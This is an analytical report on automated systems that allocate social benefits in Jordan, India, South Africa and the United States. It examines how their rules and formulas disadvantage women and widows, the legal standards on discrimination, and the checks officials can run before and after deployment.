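Governments already use automated systems to decide who receives benefits, and journalists, campaigners and judges have examined several of them. Critics tend to call these systems AI, including two that did not learn from data which households should receive help. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) is about a South African grant whose automated checks compare bank deposits with a fixed limit. Rebelo (2025), in *How to hold algorithms accountable in India*, uses the label "AI 'verification'" for a system in Telangana that links government records.

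The remedy depends on the kind of system. If a formula learned from a survey ranks widows too low, analysts need better data or a different objective. If an official wrote a rule that excludes widows, officials can rewrite it. If the system wrongly lists a widow as the owner of someone else's car, someone has to correct her record.

| System | What it does | Where its decisions come from |
|---|---|---|
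| Takaful, Jordan | Excludes some households and ranks the rest by estimated poverty | Hand-written exclusions, and a weighted formula that draws at least partly on survey data |
| Samagra Vedika, Telangana, India | Links records to find people who seem not to qualify | Machine learning to match records, and hand-written criteria |
| Social Relief of Distress grant, South Africa | Checks applicants against databases and bank accounts | Hand-written rules |
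| Rental assistance, Allegheny County, United States | Ranks tenants by their predicted risk of homelessness | A model learned from past records |

Individual cases can prove that a harm occurs and often show which step caused it, but they can't show how common it is, because people who talk to a campaigner or a journalist are not a random sample of applicants. They also can't show whether the earlier process, with clerks and paper forms, led to more mistakes.

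### Jordan's Takaful programme

Jordan launched the cash transfer programme Takaful in May 2019 with money and advice from the World Bank. In 2022 it had places for 120,000 households, which received 40 to 136 dinars a month (56 to 192 dollars). More than 400,000 households applied in the first half of that year.

Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes how the National Aid Fund, the government agency that runs Takaful, chooses among applicants. Fixed rules exclude applicants who are not Jordanian citizens and households that own a car under five years old or a business with at least 3,000 dinars in capital. The fund then ranks the remaining households with a formula that weighs 57 indicators, such as family size, housing, illness and electricity use. It enrols the households ranked poorest first, until the places run out.

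Officials wrote the exclusions by hand, but the origin of the weights is less clear. The fund models its formula on the proxy means test and told Human Rights Watch that each region's weight comes from a household survey. But it uses Ministry of Agriculture data to set the income it assumes from each farm animal, and it changed some thresholds during the pandemic. It declined to publish the weights, saying they changed constantly. Alex Hanna, a researcher who read the government's technical description at Human Rights Watch's request, could not tell whether developers had set the weights by hand or the system had learned them.

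Takaful's formula gives priority to female-headed households over otherwise identical male-headed ones. But Jordanian law makes the husband or father the head by default. A woman can be the head only if she is divorced, widowed, married to a non-Jordanian, or the eldest unmarried child of a father who has died. Most wives therefore do not benefit from the extra priority, and because Takaful pays the head of the household, they also depend on their husbands for the money.

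The clearest harm is to women whom the formula ought to favour. The formula counts only Jordanian citizens when it measures household size. Jordanian men can pass their nationality to their wives and children, but Jordanian women generally cannot, so the formula treats most families of women with foreign husbands as one-person households. One such woman, whom Human Rights Watch calls Fatima, had four children with an Egyptian husband who died in 2022. An emergency round of the programme in 2020 admitted families like hers, and she received two or three payments of about 130 dinars. After the government restricted the programme to Jordanians, the fund rejected her three times.

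One applicant's family lived on 300 dinars a month. If the formula divides income by household size, it assigns 50 dinars to each member of a family of six, but 300 to a woman who counts as living alone. Even if the fund had accepted her, she would have received only the minimum payment of 40 dinars.

The fund confirmed how it counts household members, so this finding does not rest on interviews alone. The rule applies to every family in Fatima's position, although their number is unknown. More accurate data would not help these families, because the formula works as officials intended.

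Human Rights Watch conducted 70 interviews, 36 of them with people who had applied for Takaful. Applicants must report an income equal to at least about 80% of their expenses, and if the reported income exceeds the formula's estimate, the fund uses the reported income. Abdelhameed, who works in a coffee shop in Amman, earned 250 dinars a month and had expenses of about 460. To declare them all, he would have had to claim an income of almost 370 dinars, which could have lowered his priority. He understated his expenses instead. Ten applicants said they had overstated their income or understated their expenses on the form. The fund replied that it had introduced the limit because many people were declaring high expenses and no income.

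Human Rights Watch also objects to treating high electricity use as a sign of wealth, because poor families may have old appliances and badly insulated flats. Nearly everyone it asked used 500 to 600 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with a median of 300. This is weak evidence against the indicator, because it could predict living standards well on average and still be wrong about particular families. A proper test would compare scores with measured consumption in a random sample.

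The World Bank called Takaful one of Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective programmes. The government says a simulation by the Bank showed that the formula approximates poverty well. If the formula's weights came from the same survey as the simulation, that result overstates the formula's accuracy. The fund added that about a quarter of recipient households own cars, and that families without Jordanian nationality can apply to an Islamic charity fund. Human Rights Watch responds that the charity fund reaches few people and pays little.

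Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to replace the ranking with universal benefits, such as a payment for every child. That would end ranking errors, but Fatima's children would still receive nothing if the benefit went only to citizens. The interviews cannot show that Takaful is worse than earlier programmes, which had reached only a minority of poor Jordanians, according to the government's 2019 strategy.

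### Record matching in Telangana

The Indian state of Telangana has used the Samagra Vedika system since 2016 to check whether people qualify for benefits, including subsidised food. Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) explains the system's main technique, entity resolution, in which machine learning helps decide whether entries in different databases belong to the same person.

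Suppose the food register lists Mohammed Ali, who pulls a rickshaw, and the vehicle register lists Mohammad Ali, who owns a car in the same district. The system compares their details, estimates how likely they are to be the same man, and merges the entries if the likelihood is high enough. The rickshaw puller's profile then includes a car, and a hand-written rule disqualifies his household, so his wife loses her food too. After his death, she may have to prove that the family never had a car.

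Even a low rate of false matches can remove many eligible households from a program. Suppose a million households receive food, and 2% of them own a car that disqualifies them. A system that finds 90% of these car owners and wrongly matches 1% of the other households will flag 18,000 households correctly and 9,800 wrongly, so more than a third of its flags will be wrong.

The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* describes Bismillah Bee, a widow who had waited more than seven years for her food ration. Officials trusted the algorithm over her, and when they finally accepted the error, they gave another reason for refusing her. Al Jazeera's investigation reports that the state denied Maher Bee subsidised grain because the system wrongly recorded that her family owned a car.

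The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) says that the technology has arbitrarily deleted 2 million ration cards since 2016, whereas The Reporters' Collective counts more than 15,000 people wrongly denied food. The first figure is too high as a count of mistakes, because some deletions are correct. The second probably misses many mistakes. Al Jazeera traced the second figure to a recheck that followed a 2022 order by India's Supreme Court. By July 2022, officials had reviewed about 205,700 requests and found roughly 15,500 eligible, or 7.5%. That percentage excludes families that never asked for a review.

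The state government defends the system by comparing it with the in-person checks it replaced. Jayesh Ranjan, a senior official, told Al Jazeera that those checks had depended on officials' discretion, which was opaque and led to corruption. That may be true, though none of these accounts measures how many people the inspectors wrongly refused. But an inspector who visits a home can see that there is no car outside. Combining automatic matching with a visit before any cancellation would keep some advantages of both but cost more.

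### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults without an income. It now pays 370 rand (about 23 dollars) a month to about 8 million people.

The programme disadvantaged women from the start through an eligibility rule that involved no prediction. People who already received a social grant could not apply. Most people who collect the child support grant are women, and collecting it disqualified them even though the money is for the child. Daily Maverick (2020) reported that two-thirds of the early recipients were men. In August 2021 the government changed the eligibility criteria so that unemployed carers could apply.

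The South African Social Security Agency vets each online application automatically in two steps. It first compares the application with government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It then checks with banks whether the applicant received more than 624 rand that month. If the two results conflict, the bank check prevails. The agency repeats the checks every month. The regulations call this a "proxy means test", a term usually used for regression formulas, but the agency compares a recorded amount with a fixed limit.

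Suppose a woman earns 300 rand in a month and her brother sends her 400 rand to pass on to their mother. The bank records 700 rand, so she loses the grant, although her own income is less than half the limit.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court, and in January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled largely in their favour. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the judge, Twala (2025), accepted that a large public programme needs safeguards against fraud but found the ones used here unreasonable. Both sides agreed that the databases were unreliable, since people remain in them after their circumstances change. The bank check did not account for why money had arrived or for families who share an account. The agency itself had called the check a blunt instrument in its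 reports.

Twala also inferred that the government used the checks for an improper purpose, to keep numbers down, because it had budgeted for only 10.5 million people when more than 18.3 million qualified. He held that the bank check violated the constitutional rights to equality and to social assistance.

The order struck down both kinds of check. It also limited "income" to regular earnings, required the agency to accept applications at its offices, and allowed rejected applicants to submit new evidence on appeal. The agency could still use applicants' own declarations and a questionnaire, and Twala upheld the questionnaire's questions about gifts and other money. The Treasury had argued that without bank checks, the grant would in effect go to everyone. This objection has some force because self-reported incomes are hard to verify, but it is a stronger argument for better checks than for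 these.

In the equality ruling, the court compared applicants for this grant with applicants for other grants, who can get help in person. Because it did not compare women with men, the judgment gives little guidance on whether a learned formula may rank widows lower, although it suggests that a government cannot keep using data it knows to be wrong.

Estimates of how often the checks fail measure different things. The litigants cited a 2021 estimate that outdated employment data caused the agency to reject 35% of valid claims, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* (Howson, Baduza and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 900 poor people who had gone without the grant for at least one month, and judged that an average of 76% were eligible each month. This is a share of excluded people rather than of all eligible people, so it cannot provide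 an overall error rate. Campaign groups helped distribute the online survey, which may have attracted people with a grievance. The researchers work for the Institute for Economic Justice, the think tank that brought the case. Its summary, *SRD Grant Exclusion in South Africa*, gives 89.7% instead of 76% without explaining the difference, and lists women carers among the people worst affected.

Twala granted the government leave to appeal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on August 25, 2026. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the government's lawyers said that human review of a system covering about 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis", and that anyone wrongly excluded could appeal. The Treasury said expanding the grant would cost up to 139 billion rand a year. One judge asked why people who could not afford a phone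 could not get help at an office. Roberts (2026) reports that the campaigners cited a database error rate of 33% and said that 99% of appeals fail. Those figures would undermine the argument that appeals correct the errors.

Jason Brickhill, who represented the campaigners, argued that a government that wants to limit the number of recipients should change the eligibility criteria openly. Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had not ruled by November 25, 2026. The government has extended the grant until March 2028, and its plan for a permanent income benefit is on hold until the judgment.

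### Rental assistance in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, Baumann and others worked with the Department of Human Services to build an outreach system that uses a learned rule to distribute rental assistance more effectively. Baumann describes the system in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), and the results appear in *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey, Baumann and colleagues, 2024).

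Rental assistance programmes usually help whoever applies first. A model developed by Vajiac and colleagues instead uses state and county records to rank tenants facing eviction by their risk of becoming homeless, so that the county can contact those at highest risk. They report that it outperformed simpler ways of setting priorities by at least 20% and would have identified 28% of the people whom the existing process overlooked and who later became homeless. They also checked its performance by race and gender and judged it fair on both.

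Unlike the accounts from Jordan and India, this study compares the system with an alternative. But the comparison covers only who becomes homeless, not who would keep their homes because of a rent payment. The model is a need-based rule, and some of the tenants at highest risk may lose their homes even with help.

The check by gender also depends on whom the county records as homeless. Suppose 100 women and 100 men lose their homes, but 40 of the women and 10 of the men move in with relatives and never contact a shelter, so their cases go unrecorded. A model that finds half of the recorded cases in each group will pass the check. If it finds none of the unrecorded cases, it will reach 30 of the women and 45 of the men.

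### When a disparity breaks the law

A rule that disadvantages women without mentioning sex can amount to indirect discrimination, and the legal dispute is then about whether the rule is justified. South Africa's constitution prohibits unfair discrimination, direct or indirect, on grounds that include sex, gender and marital status. It makes claims easier by presuming that discrimination on these grounds is unfair unless proven otherwise. A widow who proved that a formula disadvantaged widows would not have to prove that the government lacked a good reason for it.

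Courts in many countries also ask whether a less harmful rule would have served the same aim. Methods for learning fair rules can provide evidence on this. In the invented district of 1,000 households, the impact-based rule serves 17% of female-headed households and 50% of male-headed ones. Serving 40% of each would lower the total gain by about 9%. A government that knew this would have to explain why it did not accept that loss. If it had never calculated the figure, it would have difficulty claiming that no reasonable alternative existed.

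The main treaty is the UN Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women, adopted in 1979. It covers distinctions based on sex that have the "effect or purpose" of impairing women's rights, so a claimant need not prove hostile intent. The committee that monitors the convention confirmed in its general recommendation no. 28 (2010) that the treaty's definition of discrimination includes indirect discrimination. Article 13 guarantees women an equal right to family benefits.

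Takaful's way of counting household members is hard to reconcile with that article. Jordan joined the convention with a reservation to another provision, which gives women equal rights over their children's nationality. The reservation may protect the nationality law, but it does not mention family benefits. The government could count everyone who lives in a household without granting any of them citizenship.

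### Using sex to favour women

Article 4 of the convention allows temporary special measures that speed up equality between women and men, and does not treat them as discrimination. The committee's general recommendation no. 25 (2004) lists preferential treatment, quotas and the reallocation of resources as examples. A programme could therefore reserve places for female-headed households or give their gains extra weight. Any such measure must aim at equality and end once it has achieved that aim, so the programme needs evidence of the disadvantage and a date for reviewing the measure.

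National law often permits measures that favor disadvantaged groups. South Africa's constitution allows measures designed to protect or advance people disadvantaged by unfair discrimination, and India's allows special provision for women and children. In *Califano v. Webster* (1977), the US Supreme Court upheld a pension formula that let women exclude more of their low-earning years than men, accepting that it compensated women for past discrimination in employment.

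A poor man who heads a household alone may object that a benefit rule favouring women ignores his need. South Africa's Constitutional Court considered a similar complaint in *President of the Republic of South Africa v Hugo* (1997), in which a single father challenged President Mandela's decision to release mothers of young children from prison but not fathers. The court held that the decision discriminated against him, but not unfairly, because mothers generally carried more of the burden of raising children. A court might be less lenient with a benefit formula, because a programme that already records who cares for the children could use that information instead of sex.

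How sex enters the formula also matters. A planner who adds weight for female-headed households to reduce a known disadvantage can invoke Article 4. A regression that includes sex only as a predictor may add or deduct points for these households. If many female-headed households in a survey receive money from husbands abroad, the regression may deduct points from every female-headed household, including those of poor widows. That would be direct discrimination, and Article 4, as a provision for advancing equality, could not excuse it. Planners who want to rely on Article 4 should therefore decide beforehand that sex may raise a woman's priority but never lower it, and should check the sign of the weight whenever they update the formula.

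### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems as high-risk when public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Developers of such systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must assess the likely effects on fundamental rights before they first use a system. People significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

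These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk duties, and those for benefit systems now begin on December 2, 2027. The Act does not bind the governments of Jordan, South Africa or Telangana. It covers organisations established in the EU that use AI, but it is uncertain how far this extends to a European aid agency that selects households abroad.

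The Act also distinguishes between learned and hand-written rules, which critics often fail to do. It defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, which excludes rules that people have written in full. The model in Allegheny County would clearly qualify as AI, and the matching in Samagra Vedika probably would too. European Commission guidelines from February 2025 leave room to argue that some simple regressions are not AI, which could exempt an ordinary proxy means test. A European copy of South Africa's bank check would most likely fall outside the Act, but EU data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, would still apply.

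## What must be decided and checked before deployment

The law limits what an allocation rule may do, but officials still have to choose what it should achieve and for whom. They need to make most of these choices before anyone trains a model, because those choices determine which data to collect.

### The outcome, the period and the unit

The choice of outcome can determine which selection method looks best. Premand and Schnitzer (2018), in *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, show this with the Niger trial mentioned earlier, in which poor rural households received about 20 dollars a month for two years. They randomly assigned each of 318 villages to a proxy means test, selection by committees of villagers, or a formula for identifying households short of food. Households chosen by the proxy means test consumed 15% less per person than those chosen by villagers, and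 their poverty rate was 8 percentage points higher. The three methods performed about equally on food security, assets, income and malnutrition. Proxy means tests predict consumption, so comparing methods by consumption favours them.

Consumption is still a sensible default for a general cash programme. It covers whatever a family needs, it usually fluctuates less than income, and national surveys already record it. A programme with a narrower purpose, such as improving child nutrition, should use the outcome it aims to improve, because a household's consumption can rise while a child in it stays underweight.

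The period over which gains are measured matters as much. Suppose one family spends its grant on food and gains 150 dollars in the first year and nothing later. Another buys a calf and gains 20 dollars in the first year and 80 in each of the next three. The first family gains more in a one-year trial, but over four years the second gains 260 dollars and the first still only 150. In a famine the shorter period is right, because people are hungry now. A programme meant to help families escape poverty needs the longer one, although the people running it will have to wait for the results or rely on forecasts.

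Officials must also decide whether to count the household or each person in it. *Most of Africa's Nutritionally Deprived Women and Children Are Not Found in Poor Households* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2019) reports that about three quarters of underweight women and undernourished children in sub-Saharan Africa live outside the poorest fifth of households, and about half live outside the poorest two fifths. If nutrition were unrelated to household wealth, these shares would be 80% and 60%, so household poverty is a weak guide to who is undernourished.

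Unequal sharing within families is one possible reason. The working paper *Are Poor Individuals Mainly Found in Poor Households?* (2017) also points to health risks that rich and poor households share, which no ranking of people would remove. The main argument for selecting households is that surveys rarely record what each member consumes. A programme that selects households can still weigh and measure a sample of women and children to check whether the benefit reaches them.

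### Which groups need protection

The sex of the household head is often the only information about gender in a programme's data. *Headship and Poverty in Africa* (Brown and van de Walle, 2020) used surveys from 43 African countries to examine whether female headship identifies poor people. Women head 23% of households in those countries.

The answer depends on how analysts adjust for household size:

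$$\text{adjusted consumption} = \frac{\text{household consumption}}{(N_a + \alpha N_c)^{\theta}}$$

Here $N_a$ and $N_c$ are the numbers of adults and children, and $\alpha$ is the cost of a child relative to an adult. The exponent $\theta$ is 1 if living together saves nothing, and falls as members share more costs. When $\alpha$ and $\theta$ are both 1, the formula gives consumption per person. By that measure, poverty was 7.9 percentage points higher among male-headed households than among female-headed ones in rural areas, and 3.3 points higher in towns.

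Rural female-headed households have 3.9 members on average and male-headed ones 5.4. If two households of these sizes consume the same amount per person, the larger one looks 18% better off when total consumption is divided by household size to the power $\theta = 0.5$. Brown and van de Walle found that even a modest allowance for shared costs makes female-headed households the poorer group in East and Central Africa. In Southern Africa they are poorer with or without that allowance.

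Poverty among female-headed households also varies with marital status. About 64% of female heads are widowed or divorced and 24% are married. Households with a married female head are less likely to be poor than those with a married male head, in some cases because an absent husband sends money. Once Brown and van de Walle account for household size and other characteristics, households headed by women who are not married are poorer than male-headed ones. An agency that wants to protect women who have lost a husband's income or land should therefore record widowhood, divorce and money from absent relatives, rather than rely on the head's sex alone.

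Some World Bank researchers want to stop using household headship in poverty analysis. Brown and van de Walle reply that it helps to identify poor households in Africa when used with care, because families there can usually name the head easily. They accept that it cannot reveal poverty among wives in male-headed homes.

### Reaching wives in male-headed homes

A rule that ranks households cannot determine which member benefits, but the terms of the offer can. *Does Gender Tagging Public Works Increase Women's Participation?* (Balantrapu, Christian and colleagues, 2025) tested this in public works programmes that the UN World Food Programme ran in Haiti, Kenya and Rwanda. The study covered 2,605 households in which both a woman and a man could do the work. The programme told households in half of the 160 villages, chosen at random, that any adult could take the place, and told households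 in the other half that the places were meant for women.

| | Haiti | Kenya | Rwanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households that sent a woman when any adult could go | 25% | 14% | 39% |
| Change when places were meant for women, in points | +13 (+3 to +22) | +27 (+19 to +35) | +11 (0 to +23) |
| Change in households that sent anyone, in points | −8 (−19 to +3) | −2 (−11 to +6) | −12 (−26 to +2) |

The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals. Women's participation rose in all three countries, though the rise in Rwanda was barely statistically significant. Balantrapu and colleagues conclude that households sent a woman instead of a man. None of the falls in overall participation is statistically significant, but the intervals for Haiti and Rwanda include large falls, so some households may have dropped out.

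The programme also changed more than the wording. In Haiti and Rwanda, it told households that if a woman in the household was able to take part, only women should. In Kenya, it replaced training in cattle rearing and pasture planting with training in poultry rearing, which women traditionally do there. The Kenyan result therefore reflects both the message and the different work.

A quota for women can fill up with women who would have found paid work anyway. In Rwanda, the offer seemed to have the largest effect on women who were otherwise least likely to take part, though the evidence is weak ($p = 0.07$). The researchers could not test this in the other two countries because household characteristics did not predict women's participation well enough there. In ongoing work, they find that the open offer increased men's control over household resources and that reserving places for women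 fully offset this increase.

Who receives the benefit seems to matter less for the family as a whole when the benefit is cash. The Transfer Project's *Dispelling myths on gender and cash transfers in Africa* (2025) concludes that families can benefit whether a man or a woman collects the money, but that paying women can also increase equality. It also finds that women in Africa generally keep control of the money, alone or jointly with others.

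### Can a trial show that a group gains less?

Before it responds to a group's low gains, a programme has to know whether they really are lower. Suppose a trial covers 2,000 households, half of them receive a grant, and a quarter of each half have a female head. The trial then has 250 female-headed recipients and 250 female-headed non-recipients, and 750 male-headed households of each kind. The difference in effect between the groups combines four averages, and the uncertainty in all four adds up:

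$$SE = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{250}+\frac{1}{250}+\frac{1}{750}+\frac{1}{750}} \approx 0.103\,\sigma$$

$\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome within each of the four sets of households. Analysts usually call a difference statistically significant if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power), the true difference must be 2.8 standard errors, as *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains. The smallest difference this trial can detect with 80% power is therefore about 0.29 standard deviations. It could detect an average effect of 0.125 standard deviations, less than half as large.

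Finding no significant difference is therefore only weak evidence that the two groups benefit equally. If the grant raised consumption by 0.25 standard deviations in male-headed households and did nothing for female-headed ones, the trial would miss this difference about one time in three. Even if the estimated difference were exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.20 to +0.20 standard deviations. If the average effect were 0.25, that interval would still be consistent with a gain of 0.10 for female-headed households and 0.30 for male-headed ones.

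A programme that acts only on statistically significant differences could exclude a group because of an exaggerated gap. If the true difference is 0.125, the trial's estimate will be significant only about 23% of the time. The significant estimates will average about twice the true difference, because smaller estimates fall below the significance threshold.

In a trial of 2,000 households, recruiting equal numbers of female-headed and male-headed households lowers the smallest detectable difference only from 0.29 to 0.25. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 12,500 households with equal groups, or 16,700 if only a quarter have female heads. The second figure is more than three times the Kenyan cash transfer sample. For a group that makes up a tenth of the sample, as widows might, a trial of 2,000 can reliably detect only differences of at least 0.42. Agencies can pool trials of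 similar programmes to detect smaller differences. They can also state beforehand the largest gap they would tolerate and check whether the confidence interval rules it out.

### How to respond to a low estimated effect

If the evidence shows that widows gain less, the argument for serving others first is that money is scarce and each transfer to a widow means someone else, who may also be poor, misses a larger gain. This argument is most persuasive if widows have another source of support, such as a pension, and if no affordable change to the benefit would increase what they gain.

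A low effect may also mean that the benefit is the wrong size. In the earlier example, a widow who received 400 dollars could not afford a 600-dollar cow and bought hens instead. Suppose the hens earn her 60 dollars a year and a cow would earn 180. With a budget of 12,000 dollars, 30 grants of 400 dollars would raise widows' total yearly income by 1,800 dollars, while 20 grants of 600 dollars would raise it by 3,600. The larger grant would do more good per dollar, but ten widows would get nothing.

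Other obstacles take time or a different kind of help to overcome. A mother of small children may be unable to start a business until they go to school, so payments over several years could suit her better than a single grant. The Transfer Project describes "cash plus" programmes, which add services such as health care or training to the money. Graduation programmes go further and combine livestock or other assets with savings, training and regular visits from a coach.

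Coaching appears to matter, but *Algorithms & Empathy* (2026), a brief from the Open University research centre CSGD, reports no consensus on which parts of it help or whom they help. An agency that replaced coaches with a chatbot to save money might remove the part that widows need most.

Making payments conditional is a doubtful remedy. The Transfer Project cites a review of 35 schemes in which conditional transfers raised the odds of school enrolment by 41% and unconditional ones by 23%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Meeting conditions also often adds to women's unpaid work.

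Haushofer and colleagues warn that impact-based rules may deepen existing inequalities, which is a reason to test different versions of the benefit before excluding anyone. The best test is a trial that randomly assigns widows to these versions. Comparing widows with everyone else under a single version can show that widows gain less, but not what would help them gain more.

### Whether to use a learned rule at all

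*Demonstration Experiments* (2026) lists seven common ways to choose recipients. A programme can pay everyone, everyone in rural areas, households with a low proxy means test score, households with a child under five, households with an elderly member, or households the community selects. It can also make applying so inconvenient that better-off people don't bother. This method suits an agency with little data, but a long journey to an office may deter a single mother more than a rich man with a motorcycle.

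Learned rules make most sense when money is scarce and households differ widely, in ways officials can check, in how much they need benefits or would gain from them. Premand and Schnitzer cite simulations for nine African countries in which the budget covers a fifth of the population. A well-calibrated proxy means test would reduce the poverty rate by 23%, compared with 14.5% if everyone received an equal share. On an index that gives more weight to the poorest people, the reductions would be 48% and 22%. These simulations exclude the cost of collecting the data, so they overstate the benefit of the proxy means test.

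Universal payment avoids every exclusion error that ranking causes. It can reach wives if each adult is paid separately, and nobody needs to hide a cow or a job to qualify. With a small budget, though, the payments may be too small to matter.

Ranking can also change behaviour. Pritadrajati studied cash transfers in Indonesia whose later rounds ranked households partly by employment status and occupation. In the following year, formal employment fell by around 8%, mainly because recipients were less likely to take formal jobs. The effect was modest overall and did not last. Pritadrajati suspects that people near the cutoff feared losing future help, and notes that a complex model could make them more cautious or make the criteria too hard to game, but nobody knows which would happen.

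Categories such as age are harder to manipulate, and applicants can understand them. India has the largest example of benefits allocated by sex. Mukherjee (2026), in *Women Cash Schemes Boost Savings, Spending*, counts 15 states that pay nearly 120 million women about 1.7 trillion rupees a year, or roughly 1,200 rupees a month each. Kotiswaran and Jana (2026), in *Making Unconditional Cash Transfers Gender Transformative*, argue that such payments recognise women's unpaid work and could let women support a household without depending on marriage.

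Eligibility rules based on categories also exclude people, even without a learned ranking. Kotiswaran and Jana report that some states exclude women who have never married, and that several exclude any woman whose household owns a car, even if she has no money of her own. Hindustan Times' *15% women may lose out on Delhi's monthly payout scheme* (2026) attributes that possible loss to a limit of three children. Maharashtra removed more than 9.2 million people from its scheme, mainly because they had not completed identity checks, according to Kerala Kaumudi's *Denied state benefits* (2026).

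Choosing recipients by where they live works best where nearly everyone is poor, since it requires no data on individual households and everyone can see who qualifies. It misses poor people who live elsewhere. Letting communities choose recipients can take account of a recent illness or a failed harvest. But in Niger, some committee members tried to manipulate the selection, and almost half of respondents thought members might try to benefit themselves. Comparing the rankings of several committees reduced the problem. People in Niger slightly preferred the formulas, whereas an earlier experiment in Indonesia found people were more satisfied with community choice.

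The case for a lottery rests on the idea that a person can have a claim to help even if someone else has a stronger one. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, take this idea from the philosopher John Broome. They propose giving each person a chance proportional to the strength of their claim. If three households have claims of 5, 4 and 1 and there is one grant, their chances are 50%, 40% and 10%. Ranking the households would always give the grant to the first, even if the difference between 5 and 4 came from a faulty survey answer.

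Lotteries also spread losses across households. If three programmes use the same ranking and each serves 40% of households, 60% get nothing from any of them. If each instead runs its own lottery with equal odds, that share falls to about 22%. But a household with a weak claim will sometimes win while a desperate one loses.

A programme can reduce that risk by serving the clearest cases first and drawing lots only among households whose scores are too close to separate. Comparing the households that win and lose the draw would also show how much the benefit helps those near the cutoff. Another option is to vary the amount. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* points out that a standard proxy means test pays either the full transfer or nothing. If payments instead fell gradually as the score rose, small errors in the score would do less harm.

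### Better predictions or more places

Premand and Schnitzer conclude that the differences between selection methods in Niger were small compared with the exclusion caused by limited funding. A programme that can raise more money or move money between budgets must therefore decide whether to spend it on better predictions or on more places. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues simulated this choice using a 2015 survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households. Collecting the data for a prediction cost $13 per household and a transfer cost $100, both adjusted for local prices.

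Ethiopia has about 27.3 million households. A programme there with data on 20% of households and transfers for 5% would spend about 71 million dollars on data and 137 million on transfers. From that baseline, surveying another 10% of households would cost as much as giving transfers to another 1.3%.

Officials cannot know whether they need a better model until they have settled on an objective. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found that if the aim was to reach as many poor households as possible, the starting programme already divided its money well between data and transfers, and a larger budget should go to both. When they instead valued gains with Atkinson's function at an inequality aversion of 3, the programme should spend more on data and less on transfers, because distinguishing very poor households from moderately poor ones became more valuable.

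The size of the transfer matters too. With data on 20% of households, large transfers to a few people did the most good when the budget was small, while smaller transfers to many people did more when it was larger. The best plan switched abruptly from one to the other as the budget grew. When the programme could also change how much data it collected, the abrupt switch disappeared.

These results apply to one survey and one set of prices, and the simulation did not compare groups. Extra surveys would help women only if interviewers reached the women missing from the data.

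### Whose values set the weights

Someone has to decide how much more a gain to a poor household should count. Asking local people is appealing because they live with the result and know what hardship means there. But public opinion can work against disadvantaged groups. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found a modest but consistent tendency to favour one's own group. This does not always happen, since the surveys described earlier found that people wanted to favour indigenous households in Mexico and widows in Indonesia.

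Nowak is developing a questionnaire in six languages that asks people to divide scarce aid in 27 difficult cases, and a model to learn from their answers. A single set of weights fitted to everyone could produce a rule that no culture accepts, so the model allows eight sets. He tested it on 104 million simulated responses with known preferences. The model largely recovered those preferences, but the test doesn't show what people believe. The only real responses so far are 206 from 12 people, which Nowak set aside as internal testing.

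He also keeps the questionnaire's seven ethical criteria secret until 2030 so that future participants will not know how their answers are scored. That may suit a research study, but a programme could not fairly use weights based on secret criteria, because applicants could not challenge them. An agency can start more simply by showing residents pairs of households, asking whom they would help first, and reporting the answers separately for women, men and minorities. It should decide beforehand which protections a majority cannot override.

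### A sequence of checks

Once officials have made and published these choices, they can test the rule in the following order.

1. Audit the rule by group, using households whose data did not help to build it. For a need-based rule, compare exclusion errors among poor households. Detecting a gap between 50% and 40% with 80% power takes about 385 poor households in each group. If a quarter of households have female heads and 40% of those are poor, a random sample would have to include about 3,850 households, so it is cheaper to interview extra female-headed ones. The audit should also count people who are missing from the data. For an impact-based rule, report the confidence interval for each group's gain, not only whether the difference is significant.

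2. Run a pilot alongside the existing method before any household loses money. Visit a random sample of the households on which the two methods disagree, and record who applies, who gives up and who collects the payment. Kotiswaran and Jana recommend introducing payments in phases and collecting data before each one, which also makes a later evaluation possible. A small pilot can reveal broken procedures, but it will rarely show whether one group gains less than another.

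3. Explain each decision in terms that the applicant can check. A letter might tell a widow that the programme recorded one household member and a car, and how to correct either entry. CSGD doubts that people can freely consent to a digital system when refusing it means losing help, and argues that they should be able to return to in-person support. The office that handles corrections therefore has to be open to people without a phone.

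4. Provide an appeal to a person who can change the result, with a deadline for the answer. Nowak's rule is that software may put cases in a queue for human review but may never reject anyone. That is a useful minimum, but when money runs out, a household at the bottom of the queue gets nothing, just as if the software had rejected it. Reviewers need the time and authority to move people up, and some money in reserve for successful appeals.

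5. Monitor the rule after launch. Appeals reveal only the errors that people contest, so the programme should also visit a random sample of rejected households every year and publish the error rates by group. The Transfer Project recommends regular monitoring of what happens inside households. Interviewers can ask women privately who controls the money and whether it has caused conflict.

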